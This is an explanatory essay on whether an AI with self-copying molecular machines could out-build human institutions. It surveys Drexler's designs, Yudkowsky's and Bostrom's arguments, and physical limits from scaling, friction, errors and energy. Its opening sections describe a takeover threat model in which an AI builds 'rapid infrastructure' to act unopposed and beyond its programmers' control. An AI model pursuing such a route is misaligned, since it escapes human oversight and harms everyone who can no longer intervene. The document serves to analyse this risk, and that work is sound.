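# Could molecular-scale machines build faster than human institutions can respond?

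## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which very small machines would build products with atomic precision by placing reactive molecules in chosen positions. Some authors prefer the name atomically precise manufacturing. The idea dates from the 1980s and began as a forecast about industry. Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have also drawn on it. They argue that an AI much more capable than people, with access to such machines, could build factories, computers or weapons on a large scale before any government understood what was happening.

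Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this argument its best-known short form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It has five premises:

1. An AI could think much faster than people do, by a factor of thousands or even a million.
2. At first it could act on the physical world only through human hands and ordinary factories, and their slowness would hold it back.
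3. Molecular-scale machines would work very fast and could build copies of themselves, so that a small first batch could grow into a large industry.
4. Once the AI had such machines it would no longer have to wait for anyone, and physical events would run at its speed.
5. Human institutions need days to years to notice a development, decide what to do about it and act, and so could not respond in time.

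If all five hold, people could not intervene once the first machines were working, so any protection would have to be in place beforehand.

These premises need different kinds of evidence. How fast small machines could work and whether they could copy themselves are questions of physics and engineering. How fast an AI could think, whether it could design the machines at all, and what it would want are questions about AI. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring what a system would choose to do from what it could do. How much time institutions need is a question about people. The relevant measure is response time, the time from an event to effective human action, including detection, attribution, decision and execution. The other two premises each need more than one kind of evidence. Hands and factories are slow partly for mechanical reasons and partly because people sleep, queue orders and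 ask for permission. Whether events would run at the AI's speed depends on both the AI and the physics of supply, energy and transport.

### Drexler's molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler brought the physical half of the argument to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "replicating assemblers" that would build many things, including more machines like themselves. The working part of an assembler would be a molecular manipulator, a proposed machine tens to hundreds of nanometres long that moves reactive molecules to chosen places on a workpiece. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) In Drexler's sketch, a device reads a tape and sends mechanical signals to an arm. Conveyors supply molecules, some to power the motors and others as building material. The arm moves each piece of material into position, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the unfinished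 structure.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint this passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), their survey of machines that copy themselves. The chemistry involved is called mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually run reactions in solution, but an assembler would hold the molecules and use physical force to supply any energy the reaction needed. Freitas and Merkle also correct the common exaggeration that Drexler promised a universal machine. He wrote that assemblers would "not be able to build everything that could exist".

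Drexler argued by comparison that assemblers would be fast. A fast enzyme such as carbonic anhydrase processes almost a million molecules a second, even without a conveyor to bring up the next one. A human arm can flap up and down several times a second, and an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter, so it could move far more often. He estimated that an assembler could handle a million atoms a second and copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

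Those two estimates are of operating frequency and replication time, which both matter throughout the debate. Operating frequency is the number of work cycles a machine completes each second. Replication time is how long a machine system takes to make a full working copy of itself. Doubling time is a better measure of an industry's growth than either. It is how long a whole stock of machines takes to double, including the time needed for supply, energy and transport. It depends heavily on closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself. A system with low closure has to wait for deliveries, which limits its growth even if its machines work fast.

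Small machines would also have to make large products. Drexler's answer was convergent assembly, in which each stage joins parts made by a smaller and faster stage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contains his illustration of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have assembled from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Only ten such levels would separate the car from molecules, since ten levels of a thousand allow for 10<sup>30</sup> pieces and a car contains between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. In *Looking Forward*, the first chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and his co-authors offered lay readers a simpler comparison, to an automated factory that is a million times smaller than usual and works a million times faster.

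Readers linked fast molecular machines to artificial intelligence almost at once. A 1987 column about *Engines of Creation* in the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! looked ahead to a time when artificial thought would outrun human understanding and "invisible machines can transform a solar system in days". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit Drexler co-founded, has described a more modest combination that would not require an AI with the full range of human abilities. Engineering software would design products for molecular factories thousands of times faster than human teams could. The factories would make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, so each technology would speed up the other.

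In a letter to readers of a later edition of the book, Drexler blamed a misreading of it for a public misconception that made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade. He still held to the claim about speed. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a line from Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) saying that the physical revolution, "if unconstrained, could unfold at the speed of new digital media". Hanson reads Drexler as worried about sudden imbalances of military power between states. The separate worry about an AI acting on its own account came into the argument mainly through Yudkowsky.

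### Yudkowsky's "rapid infrastructure"

Yudkowsky (2006) had a draft of the chapter ready two years before the book came out. He argues that no law of nature requires physical operations to take seconds. Elementary molecular interactions take femtoseconds or picoseconds (quadrillionths or trillionths of a second), and Drexler's 1992 technical analysis described manipulators that would complete more than a million mechanical operations a second. Yudkowsky calls it a failure of imagination to think that a fast mind is no great threat because it can act only as fast as the human hands it depends on.

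That figure matched his estimate for thought. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, one two-millionth of the speed of light, and each synaptic operation uses more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for an irreversible computation at room temperature. From these figures he inferred that a brain could physically run a million times as fast as a human one, without being smaller or colder. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

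Some simple algebra shows why he cared about the match. Suppose an AI thinks *S* times as fast as a person and its tools complete *f* cycles a second. Each cycle then takes *S*/*f* seconds of the AI's subjective time. If *S* is a million and the tool is a human hand that makes one movement a second, the AI waits a million subjective seconds, or about eleven and a half days, for each movement. If the tool is a manipulator that completes a million cycles a second, the AI waits one subjective second per cycle, roughly as long as a person waits for their own hand to move.

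Yudkowsky makes the same point with a story. A human civilization is locked in a box and can touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. (At one micron per second, an arm takes eleven and a half days to cross a metre.) He thinks the people inside would put all their creativity into finding the shortest path to faster arms. An accelerated AI would be in the same position. It would look for what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning any way of changing the physical world on a large scale in very little time.

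He thinks molecular manufacturing fits that description because its elementary operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machines could make more of themselves. He allows that other technologies might also fit, so the term covers more than molecular machines. He sketches a route that he imagines would take an AI about a week. After that, events would happen on the AI's timescale, unless it preferred to act on a human one, and it could potentially "rewrite the solar system unopposed".

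Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, to argue that slow research can produce a fast result. The physicists needed years to get the reactor built, but the chain reaction then ran on the timescale of nuclear interactions rather than that of human discussion. He applies the comparison to an AI that improves its own intelligence. The argument about rapid infrastructure similarly describes a slow approach to a threshold, followed by a fast process.

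He concludes that a plan for safe AI must not assume that programmers can monitor or rewrite the system against its will, or threaten it with superior military force. The indispensable protection, in his view, is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. He also describes a possible first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He treats politics as slow, writing that strategies that need most of the people concerned to cooperate can sometimes work "if you have decades in which to do your work". But he measures the crisis itself against the speed of an individual brain, saying that people would have lost by the time their neurons had finished the thought that they should do something. He mostly leaves it to the reader to get from slow neurons to slow institutions.

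### Bostrom's fast minds and three takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the theme in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that carried these ideas to a much wider audience. One of his forms of superintelligence is a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon; at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. To such a mind the outside world would seem to move in slow motion. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, a friend drops a teacup and the fast observer watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.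 (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which at that speed-up comes to about an hour and a quarter, so Bostrom's friend must be holding the cup rather high.)

Bostrom saw two ways for a fast mind to cope with a slow world. It could work mostly with digital objects, or it could act on matter through nanoscale manipulators, which can move faster than large ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, says the mind might cope by being "very tiny, or virtual". Bostrom's brief remark explains what a fast mind would find convenient. It does not imply Yudkowsky's further claim that such a mind would use its manipulators to build an industry nobody could stop.

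Bostrom's classification of takeoffs was more influential. He defines a takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level, and he sorts takeoffs by how long they last because that determines what people would have time to do.

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments could try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and build new systems of security or surveillance.
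- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or solve hard problems of coordination. They would have to make do with the institutions and systems that they already had.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It leaves almost no room for deliberation, and people might notice nothing before the matter was settled. At the slower end they might still manage some simple action, provided that someone had planned it in advance.

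Bostrom expected that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

The reading-group guide uses a shoplifting example to show the difference between acting and deliberating. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could. The company as a whole did its thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, when it decided on its procedures and put an employee there, and it does no new problem-solving during the theft.

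Bostrom's takeoff classes measure how fast an AI's intelligence grows, which is easy to confuse with how fast it can build things. That growth could happen entirely inside a data centre. An AI might go through a fast takeoff and then wait months for laboratories and couriers, or it might improve over decades in full view and then build very quickly. Takeoff speed affects how much warning people get, while the argument from molecular machines is about how long they have once construction starts.

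### Later versions

Since Bostrom's book, several authors have restated parts of the argument with different numbers or without the molecular machines. Anders Sandberg's *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2018) treats speed gaps as a profound challenge to governance in general. It notes that governance systems are partly human and partly computational, so they have speed gaps of their own. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a longer timescale. It argues that AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. This version of the fifth premise needs neither self-copying machines nor a fast takeoff.

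Yudkowsky has kept the molecular machines but changed his argument for them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, relies on examples from living cells instead of the Drexler calculations used in the 2008 chapter. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells, takes as many as 200 steps a second. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that copy themselves, and their numbers can double in less than a day. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble a great range of structures from coded instructions. The supplement treats these as a lower bound on what engineering could achieve. It also gives a more cautious figure for thinking speed, at least ten thousand times human speed on existing computer hardware, compared with a million times in the earlier chapter. Even at the lower figure, one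 day amounts to about 27 years of human thinking.

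## Why would smaller machines work faster?

Drexler's estimate of a million operations a second depends on simple geometry. At a given speed, a part finishes a short trip sooner than a long one. If a machine's arm moves at speed *v* and each work cycle covers a distance roughly equal to the arm's length *L*, then a cycle takes *L*/*v* seconds and the operating frequency is

*f* = *v*/*L*.

If a machine is scaled down in proportion and its parts still move at the same speed, the number of movements it makes per second rises by the same factor as its length falls. A robot arm one metre long that moves at a metre per second makes about one movement a second, so a copy one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) long would make about a million movements a second at the same speed.

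The claim that *v* stays the same needs defending, because a smaller machine also has weaker motors. The strength of materials supports it. A solid part can bear only so much force per unit of cross-section, so the largest force it can take falls with the square of its length, while its mass falls with the cube. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the greatest acceleration the part can survive is proportional to 1/*L*. *What can we learn from scaling*, a set of notes from the University of Basel, gives this as the reason people find it hard to hit a fly. A part that starts from rest with acceleration *a* covers its own length in √(2*L*/*a*) seconds. If *a* is proportional to 1/*L*, that time is proportional to *L*, so distance and time shrink together and the speed stays the same.

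The result depends on the kind of force. Wereley (2014), in *ME 517*, an engineering course at Purdue University, runs the same calculation for forces that shrink at different rates. If force falls with the square of size, travel time falls in proportion to size. If force falls with the cube, as weight does, time falls only with the square root of size, so a machine a million times smaller would be only a thousand times faster. If force falls with the fourth power, shrinking the machine does not change travel time. Elastic forces in solid parts follow the square, and so does the electrostatic force between charged plates at a fixed field strength. Machines that work through stiff parts and electrostatic motors can therefore achieve the full millionfold gain.

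The same law follows from vibration. An object's natural frequency is proportional to √(*k*/*m*), where *k* is its stiffness and *m* its mass. If every dimension of a solid object shrinks by the same factor, *k* falls in proportion to its length *L* and *m* in proportion to *L*³, so the frequency rises as 1/*L*. This is why small bells ring at a higher pitch than large ones.

All of this treats matter as continuous, which it is not at the scale of a few atoms. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, objects to that assumption throughout Drexler's treatment and would drop continuum models at this scale altogether, even if the alternative required far more computing. He still accepts that small machines would be fast, partly because biological molecules are. He leaves open how fast, and points out that a million cycles a second is very different in practice from a billion.

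### How fast the arm has to move

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the figures for a manipulator from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) as about a million operations a second over paths of 10 nanometres. The arm would have to move at one centimetre per second, or two if it had to go out and come back in each operation. A human hand easily moves at a metre per second, and at that speed the same arm could make a hundred million strokes of 10 nanometres every second.

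The design therefore runs at about a hundredth of the frequency that the scaling law would allow at the speed of a hand. Drexler had made a similar comparison in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He wrote that for an arm so short, a million movements a second would be like a human arm moving about once a minute, which he called "sluggish".

The arm would still be complicated. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes one 100 nanometres long, with a few million atoms and roughly a hundred moving parts. It would run without lubricant, because at that scale a lubricant molecule would act like grit.

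Early machines might benefit little from this scaling law, because it concerns the size of whatever has to move, which may be much larger than the thing being made. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* predicts that the first simple assembler will be a device of ordinary size, perhaps a modified microscope, that handles nanoscale parts. Its large components might have to turn and slide for each new part, so assembly would be very slow.

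### Output per kilogram

A machine's output depends on how much material it handles in each cycle as well as on its frequency. A machine a million times shorter than another has 10<sup>−18</sup> of its mass and, if the proportions stay the same, handles pieces with 10<sup>−18</sup> of the mass. It does this a million times as often, so its output is 10<sup>−12</sup> of the large machine's. A trillion of the small machines would match the large one's output with a millionth of its total mass. Output per kilogram of machinery thus rises by the same factor as the frequency.

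The link between size and speed is central to Drexler's case. In a 2003 exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he said that making moving parts a million times smaller multiplies their frequency by a million and, in a factory, raises their productivity per unit mass by the same factor.

Specific designs vary a good deal around this rule. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that an assembler of five million atoms with a manipulator could place 500,000 atoms a second, a tenth of its own mass. A molecular mill, in which moving parts repeat one fixed operation as on a production line, might contain only 250,000 atoms and place a million a second, four times its own mass. The mill is about forty times as productive per kilogram, but the manipulator is far more versatile. Both figures cover only placing atoms, so neither gives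 a replication time.

### Why large products take longer

Fast arms are not enough to make large objects. Rintamaki notes that one device placing a million atoms a second would need 10<sup>18</sup> seconds to place 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. That is more than 30 billion years for about 20 grams of carbon. A practical factory would need vast numbers of devices working at once and some way to combine what they make.

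In convergent assembly, the usual proposal, the later stages handle large parts with large machinery, which the scaling law makes slow. Drexler writes in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013) that nanoscale machinery could be about a million times as productive per unit mass as conventional machinery. In a full production system, however, the speed at which the largest components go together limits the throughput. He concludes that a complete system, from raw materials to products, would be about as productive as *final assembly* in conventional manufacturing.

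In Ralph Merkle's version of the scheme, as described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each module joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide. The last module makes an object one metre across in an assumed 100 seconds. A module half as large moves its parts half as far at the same speed, so it needs 50 seconds, and the one before that needs 25. Each module takes its blocks from four modules half its size. In 100 seconds, the four that supply the last module make two blocks each, which gives it the eight it needs.

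| Width of the block | Modules at this stage | Time to make one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 100 seconds |
| 0.5 metres | 4 | 50 seconds |
| 0.25 metres | 16 | 25 seconds |
| about 1 millimetre | about a million | about 0.1 seconds |
| about 1 micron | about a trillion | about 0.0001 seconds |

Thirty doublings lead from a nanometre to a metre. (Drexler's car needed only ten levels because each of them joined a thousand pieces instead of eight.) If each module starts as soon as it has its first four blocks, the total time for the first product is

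100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … < 200 seconds.

Adding more small stages never brings the total time to 200 seconds, because each stage takes half as long as the next larger one. If every module has to wait for all eight blocks, the total rises to about 300 seconds. In either case, once the line is full, a product emerges every 100 seconds. Material passes through every stage at about the same average speed. One metre in 100 seconds and one nanometre in 100 nanoseconds are both one centimetre per second, the speed of the manipulator in *Nanosystems*.

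In this example, everything up to millimetre-sized parts takes about a fifth of a second. Speeding up the molecular steps would therefore save almost no time, while slowing the last stage alone to an hour would bring the total to just over an hour. The 100 seconds is an illustration, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the exact figure unimportant to its conclusions. That is true of the architecture, but the figure largely determines how long people would have before the first large product appeared. Drexler's own worked design is slower, and Rintamaki reports that it is a one-kilogram system that builds a one-kilogram object in about an hour and gives off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat. Rintamaki suspends judgement on this calculation because nobody has come close to convergent assembly and the result depends on Drexler having counted most sources of friction.

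The pace of the last stage also weakens the match between the speeds of thought and tools that attracted Yudkowsky. Even if the first metre-sized product took only 200 seconds to make, an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would wait more than six subjective years for it. The AI would still have an enormous advantage over a person, but it would have to wait for machinery, much as it would for human hands. Very small products would avoid most of the delay because they need none of the large stages.

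### Thermal motion

Heat makes every small part shake, and an arm that shakes too much puts its molecule in the wrong place. The size of the shaking depends on the arm's stiffness *k*<sub>s</sub>, meaning the force needed to push its tip a given distance out of position. The typical (root-mean-square) displacement is

*x* = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*<sub>s</sub>),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Drexler thinks that careful design can typically achieve a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre. At 300 K, about room temperature, that keeps the displacement below 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, roughly a tenth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

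Occasional larger excursions matter more than the typical one. Drexler takes 1.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres as a typical tolerance, about ten times the root-mean-square displacement. Bending the arm that far takes an energy of ½*k*<sub>s</sub>*d*², where *d* is the tolerance, or about 54 times *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*. Thermal motion very rarely supplies so much energy at once. He concludes that stiffness and generous tolerances together could hold errors from this cause to rates such as 10<sup>−15</sup> per operation. At that rate, an arm performing a million operations a second would make one such error about every 32 years.

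The error rate is extremely sensitive to these assumptions because the chance of an excursion falls exponentially with the energy it requires. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre instead of 20, the barrier drops to about five times *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, and misplacements become common. A tighter tolerance also raises the error rate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says that placing pairs of carbon atoms on one particular diamond surface probably requires an accuracy of 0.2 to 0.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres. If thermal displacements have to stay within that range too, an arm at room temperature would need to be about eight times as stiff as Drexler's minimum for the loosest tolerance and about fifty times as stiff for the tightest. Otherwise it would have to work at a much lower temperature or make more errors. His 20 newtons per metre is therefore suitable for reactions that tolerate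 a fairly large displacement, but it may not be enough for building diamond.

Thermal motion also limits how far designers can shrink machines to gain speed. If an arm's shape and material stay the same, its stiffness falls in proportion to its length. The tip of a smaller arm therefore shakes over a greater distance, while the atoms it has to place stay the same size.

### Friction and unreliable reactions

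The heat from friction grows with operating frequency. Wereley shows that when forces scale with the square of size, power per unit volume rises as 1/*L*, just as frequency does. A manipulator running at a million operations a second dissipates about a tenth of a trillionth of a watt, according to figures in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A kilogram of these manipulators, each containing five million atoms and made mainly of carbon, would give off about a megawatt. Drexler's complete one-kilogram factory would give off 1.1 kilowatts, about a thousandth of that, so most of its mass cannot consist of manipulators running at that speed.

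Machines lose less power to drag when they run slowly. If drag is proportional to speed, the power lost to it is proportional to the square of speed, so an arm that moves at a centimetre per second loses a ten-thousandth as much as one that moves at a metre per second. It is unclear how large the drag would be. Rintamaki says that studies of mechanical computing at this scale have found more forms of friction than Drexler calculated. One of his readers, Mark Friedenbach, replied that those findings concern the sliding rods of a mechanical computer and would not apply to motors or gearboxes. Rintamaki answered that friction in nanomachines remains poorly understood and needs experiments. Wear is also a concern, because a very thin bearing has little material to lose.

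Chemistry sets a different limit, because shortening the arm that holds a molecule does not by itself speed up the reaction. Suppose two molecules held together react at random, at an average rate *r*. The chance that they have not reacted after a time *t* is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. To bring that chance down to 10<sup>−15</sup>, *rt* must be about 35. If each cycle allows a tenth of a microsecond for the reaction, it must happen within about three nanoseconds on average. If the reaction were ten times slower, either the arm would have to wait a full microsecond, which would nearly double the cycle time, or many more reactions would fail. Drexler therefore selects favourable and well-understood reactions, so the claimed speed applies to a restricted chemistry and not to any product one might want.

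Some errors would remain, and larger products would contain more of them. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. If a factory placed them one at a time with an error rate of 10<sup>−15</sup>, it would make about 50 billion errors. With convergent assembly, the factory could test small blocks and discard defective ones before building them into anything larger. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites one analysis that found this could yield complex structures without high accuracy at any single step. It also cites a warning by Tad Hogg that production collapses if the discard rate is too high, often at a fairly abrupt threshold.

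Discarding works only if the factory can detect the fault. Rintamaki criticises Drexler for assuming that failures would happen quickly and be easy to detect, when some might develop slowly. He says Yudkowsky, who otherwise relied on Drexler's figures, made the same criticism.

### Enzymes and ribosomes

Biologists have measured the speeds of molecular machines in living cells, which provides a check on these calculations. The fastest enzymes match the proposed manipulator's speed. *Proton transfer reactions*, a review article, gives human carbonic anhydrase II a maximum rate of about a million reactions a second. The enzyme turns carbon dioxide and water into bicarbonate, and its slowest step is thought to be moving a proton away from the reaction site. But carbonic anhydrase is unusually fast. A table in *Enzymes*, an introductory review, lists it at 600,000 reactions a second, compared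 with 93,000 for catalase, 100 for the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and one for tyrosinase.

A single site on the enzyme carbonic anhydrase can bind a molecule, change it chemically and release it a million times a second. This doesn't show that a machine could build things at that rate, because the enzyme only repeats one reaction on small molecules that drift in from the surrounding water. It doesn't select different parts or put each one at a chosen place on a growing structure.

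Ribosomes do something much closer to manufacturing, since they select the amino acid each instruction specifies and add it to a chain. Drexler cites them as a working demonstration of every basic operation his proposal needs, though in a very different setting. But a ribosome adds at most a few tens of amino acids a second, which makes it tens of thousands of times slower than the proposed manipulator in operations per second. The gap is smaller when measured in atoms, since each amino acid adds about fifteen. A ribosome adding twenty amino acids a second would place about 300 atoms a second, compared with 500,000 for the manipulator.

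The ribosome is slow partly because it has to wait for random motion to bring the right amino acid, attached to a carrier molecule, and has to reject wrong ones. Drexler's design would avoid much of that wait by delivering parts in a known order on conveyors. This is a reasonable argument that ribosomes do not set an upper limit on speed. It also means that biology provides no example of a machine with both an enzyme's speed and a ribosome's ability to follow instructions, which Drexler needs. Rintamaki finds ribosomes a useful model but doubts that biology can show that Drexler's machines are possible, because their materials and working environment would be so different.

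## How quickly could such machines multiply, and what would limit them?

A single manipulator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product, as Phoenix (2003) points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. A useful factory needs trillions of manipulators, and the only practical way to get them is for the machines to build each other.

If a stock starts with one machine and doubles every *τ* seconds, then after *t* seconds it contains

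*N* = 2<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup>

machines. The replication time of 1,000 seconds that Drexler gave in *Engines of Creation* comes from an example, a replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and places a million atoms a second. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, which with the other parts came to less than 150 million. He then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin. If only the original did any copying, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. If every copy joined in, there would be more than 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

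Twenty doublings multiply a stock about a million times. At 1,000 seconds each they take 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives 200,000 seconds for the same growth, which looks like a slip of a factor of ten.)

### Replication times on paper

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates a replication time for a system that consists entirely of general-purpose manipulators:

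1. Each arm, with its supporting structure, contains 10 million atoms.
2. To place one atom, the arm makes two motions of a microsecond each, one to the workpiece and one back. It therefore places 500,000 atoms a second.
3. At that rate, it takes 20 seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.
4. A factor of two for overhead brings the total to 40 seconds.

In one line,

*τ* = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> atoms × 2 motions × 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds = 40 seconds.

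The number of arms at the start does not affect the doubling time, because twice as many arms have twice as much to copy. It does affect how long the system takes to reach a useful size. The example starts with 50,000 arms, which together place 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> atoms a second. Its target is 10<sup>20</sup> atoms a second, or about half a cubic millimetre of diamond a second, a threshold for large-scale production that the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall chose arbitrarily. Reaching it requires a four-billion-fold increase in output, which takes almost 32 doublings, or 1,276 seconds (about 21 minutes).

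The target is still small in everyday terms. Half a cubic millimetre of diamond weighs about two milligrams, and all the arms together would weigh about 40 milligrams. But if nothing slowed them down, the arms would double another 25 times in the next 17 minutes and weigh more than a tonne.

Doubling the target adds only 40 seconds to the total. The time per motion matters much more. If each motion took ten microseconds instead of one, each replication would take 400 seconds and the 32 doublings would take three and a half hours.

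The book repeats the calculation for molecular mills. A mill contains a fortieth as many atoms as an arm. Its conveyor moves at five millimetres a second past work stations ten nanometres apart, so it performs 500,000 operations a second. With the same allowance for overhead, a set of mills copies itself in one second and reaches the target in 28 seconds. But a new mill could not start making products until the other mills in its set were finished, whereas a new arm could start on whatever job came next.

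A mill system that copies itself must also have closure, meaning that it can make all of its own parts. Each station performs a single operation, so the system would need a station for every step in making those parts. Phoenix left mills out of his design because nobody had worked out how many stations that would take. He thought the set might be large and hard to design, and might grow unpredictably as designers added products. The one-second figure depends on the assumption that a hundred types of part would be enough.

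Other estimates of replication time vary widely. In a footnote, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Drexler's *Nanosystems* gives about 3 seconds for mills and 5 for manipulators under some choices of parameters. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates about 100 seconds for a free-living machine that would feed on plants and animals. The machine would have two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and would contain about 70 million atoms in all. Freitas considers whether faster arms could cut the time to one second, and calls that limit "rather aggressive and probably unachievable". Faster arms would run hotter and so be less reliable. For example, a force sensor ten nanometres across would misread a small force 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% of the time at 500 K and 16% of the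 time at 1,000 K.

Some designs are much slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one that performs about 200 operations a second and builds something as complex as itself in about a day. Phoenix starts from a design by Ralph Merkle that needs 28 hours to place a billion atoms, because it receives its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid. Phoenix's version uses a faster means of control and would take about three hours. His tabletop factory would weigh 9.4 kilograms and make about four kilograms of product in each three-hour cycle, so it would need about seven hours to produce its own weight. He warns that any numerical results "must be viewed with suspicion" because so much about the devices is unknown.

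These replication times are all design calculations, since nobody has built any of the machines. They range from a second to a day, a factor of more than 80,000, and the shortest come from the calculations that include the fewest parts. The one-second and 40-second estimates count mills or arms and allow a factor of two for everything else. Phoenix's estimate is longer mainly because he assumes slower fabricators, but it also covers a whole working system, with computers, walls, cooling channels, cranes and a casing.

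### Energy

Each kilogram of machine takes energy to build, so building faster requires more power. Freitas uses Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules per kilogram (28 kilowatt-hours) for processing carbon-rich materials when saving energy is not a main aim of the design. This corresponds roughly to the energy of the strongest chemical bonds. By Freitas's figures, photosynthesis uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it captures, so plants are not dramatically more efficient. Phoenix allows 500 megajoules per kilogram to cover friction, computing and wasted chemical energy.

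Drexler thought that a machine might in theory use only about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram of product, if almost every step were reversible and the machine recovered the energy it put in. Freitas knows of no design that could do this. The one-kilogram factory in *Nanosystems* would use more than that, giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat while making a kilogram of product per hour, or about four megajoules per kilogram.

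The power needed per kilogram of machine is the energy needed to build a kilogram divided by the replication time. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, copying in 100 seconds takes one megawatt per kilogram. Freitas gives both figures but does not make this calculation. The table applies it to the other designs, using his 100 megajoules per kilogram for each.

| Design | Replication time | Power per kilogram |
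|---|---|---|
| Mills (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*) | 1 second | 100 megawatts |
| Mills (*Nanosystems*) | about 3 seconds | 33 megawatts |
| Manipulators (*Nanosystems*) | about 5 seconds | 20 megawatts |
| Manipulators (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*) | 40 seconds | 2.5 megawatts |
| Biomass-eating machine (Freitas) | 100 seconds | 1 megawatt |
| Replicator in a bottle (Drexler) | 1,000 seconds | 100 kilowatts |
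| Tabletop factory (Phoenix) | about 7 hours | 4 kilowatts |

These are very high powers for such small masses. Freitas says that nanomachine designs typically need between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>9</sup> watts per cubic metre, compared with 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> for living things. At the density he assumes for his machines, a megawatt per kilogram is 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> watts per cubic metre, twice the top of his range for nanomachines. The one-second mills would need about 200 times the top of that range. To keep up that speed, they would have to use far less than 100 megajoules per kilogram.

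Energy would hardly limit growth at first. The 40 milligrams of arms in the 21-minute example would need only about 100 watts to keep doubling every 40 seconds. But the power needed doubles each time the stock does. A one-gigawatt power station could keep a tonne of machines copying themselves every 100 seconds. After the first 100 seconds there would be two tonnes, which would need two such stations to continue at the same rate.

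Once a stock of machines is using all the power available to it, faster copying no longer makes it grow faster. With *P* watts, the machines can build at most *P*/*E* kilograms a second, where *E* is the energy in joules needed to build each kilogram, so growth becomes steady instead of exponential. A ten-megawatt industrial connection, for example, would allow 8.6 tonnes a day at 100 megajoules per kilogram, whether the machines could copy themselves in one second or in 1,000 seconds.

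Machines that collect their own sunlight do not depend on a fixed power supply, because they can build more collectors as they multiply. Suppose that each kilogram of machinery has one square metre of collector, which receives an average of 200 watts over day and night and converts all of it to useful work. Gathering the 100 megajoules needed to build another kilogram would take 500,000 seconds, or about six days. That is 5,000 times longer than the 100 seconds in which the arms might be able to copy themselves. At 20% efficiency, doubling would take about a month. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a published design, but they show that the power supply can make doubling much slower than the machinery's operating frequency would allow.

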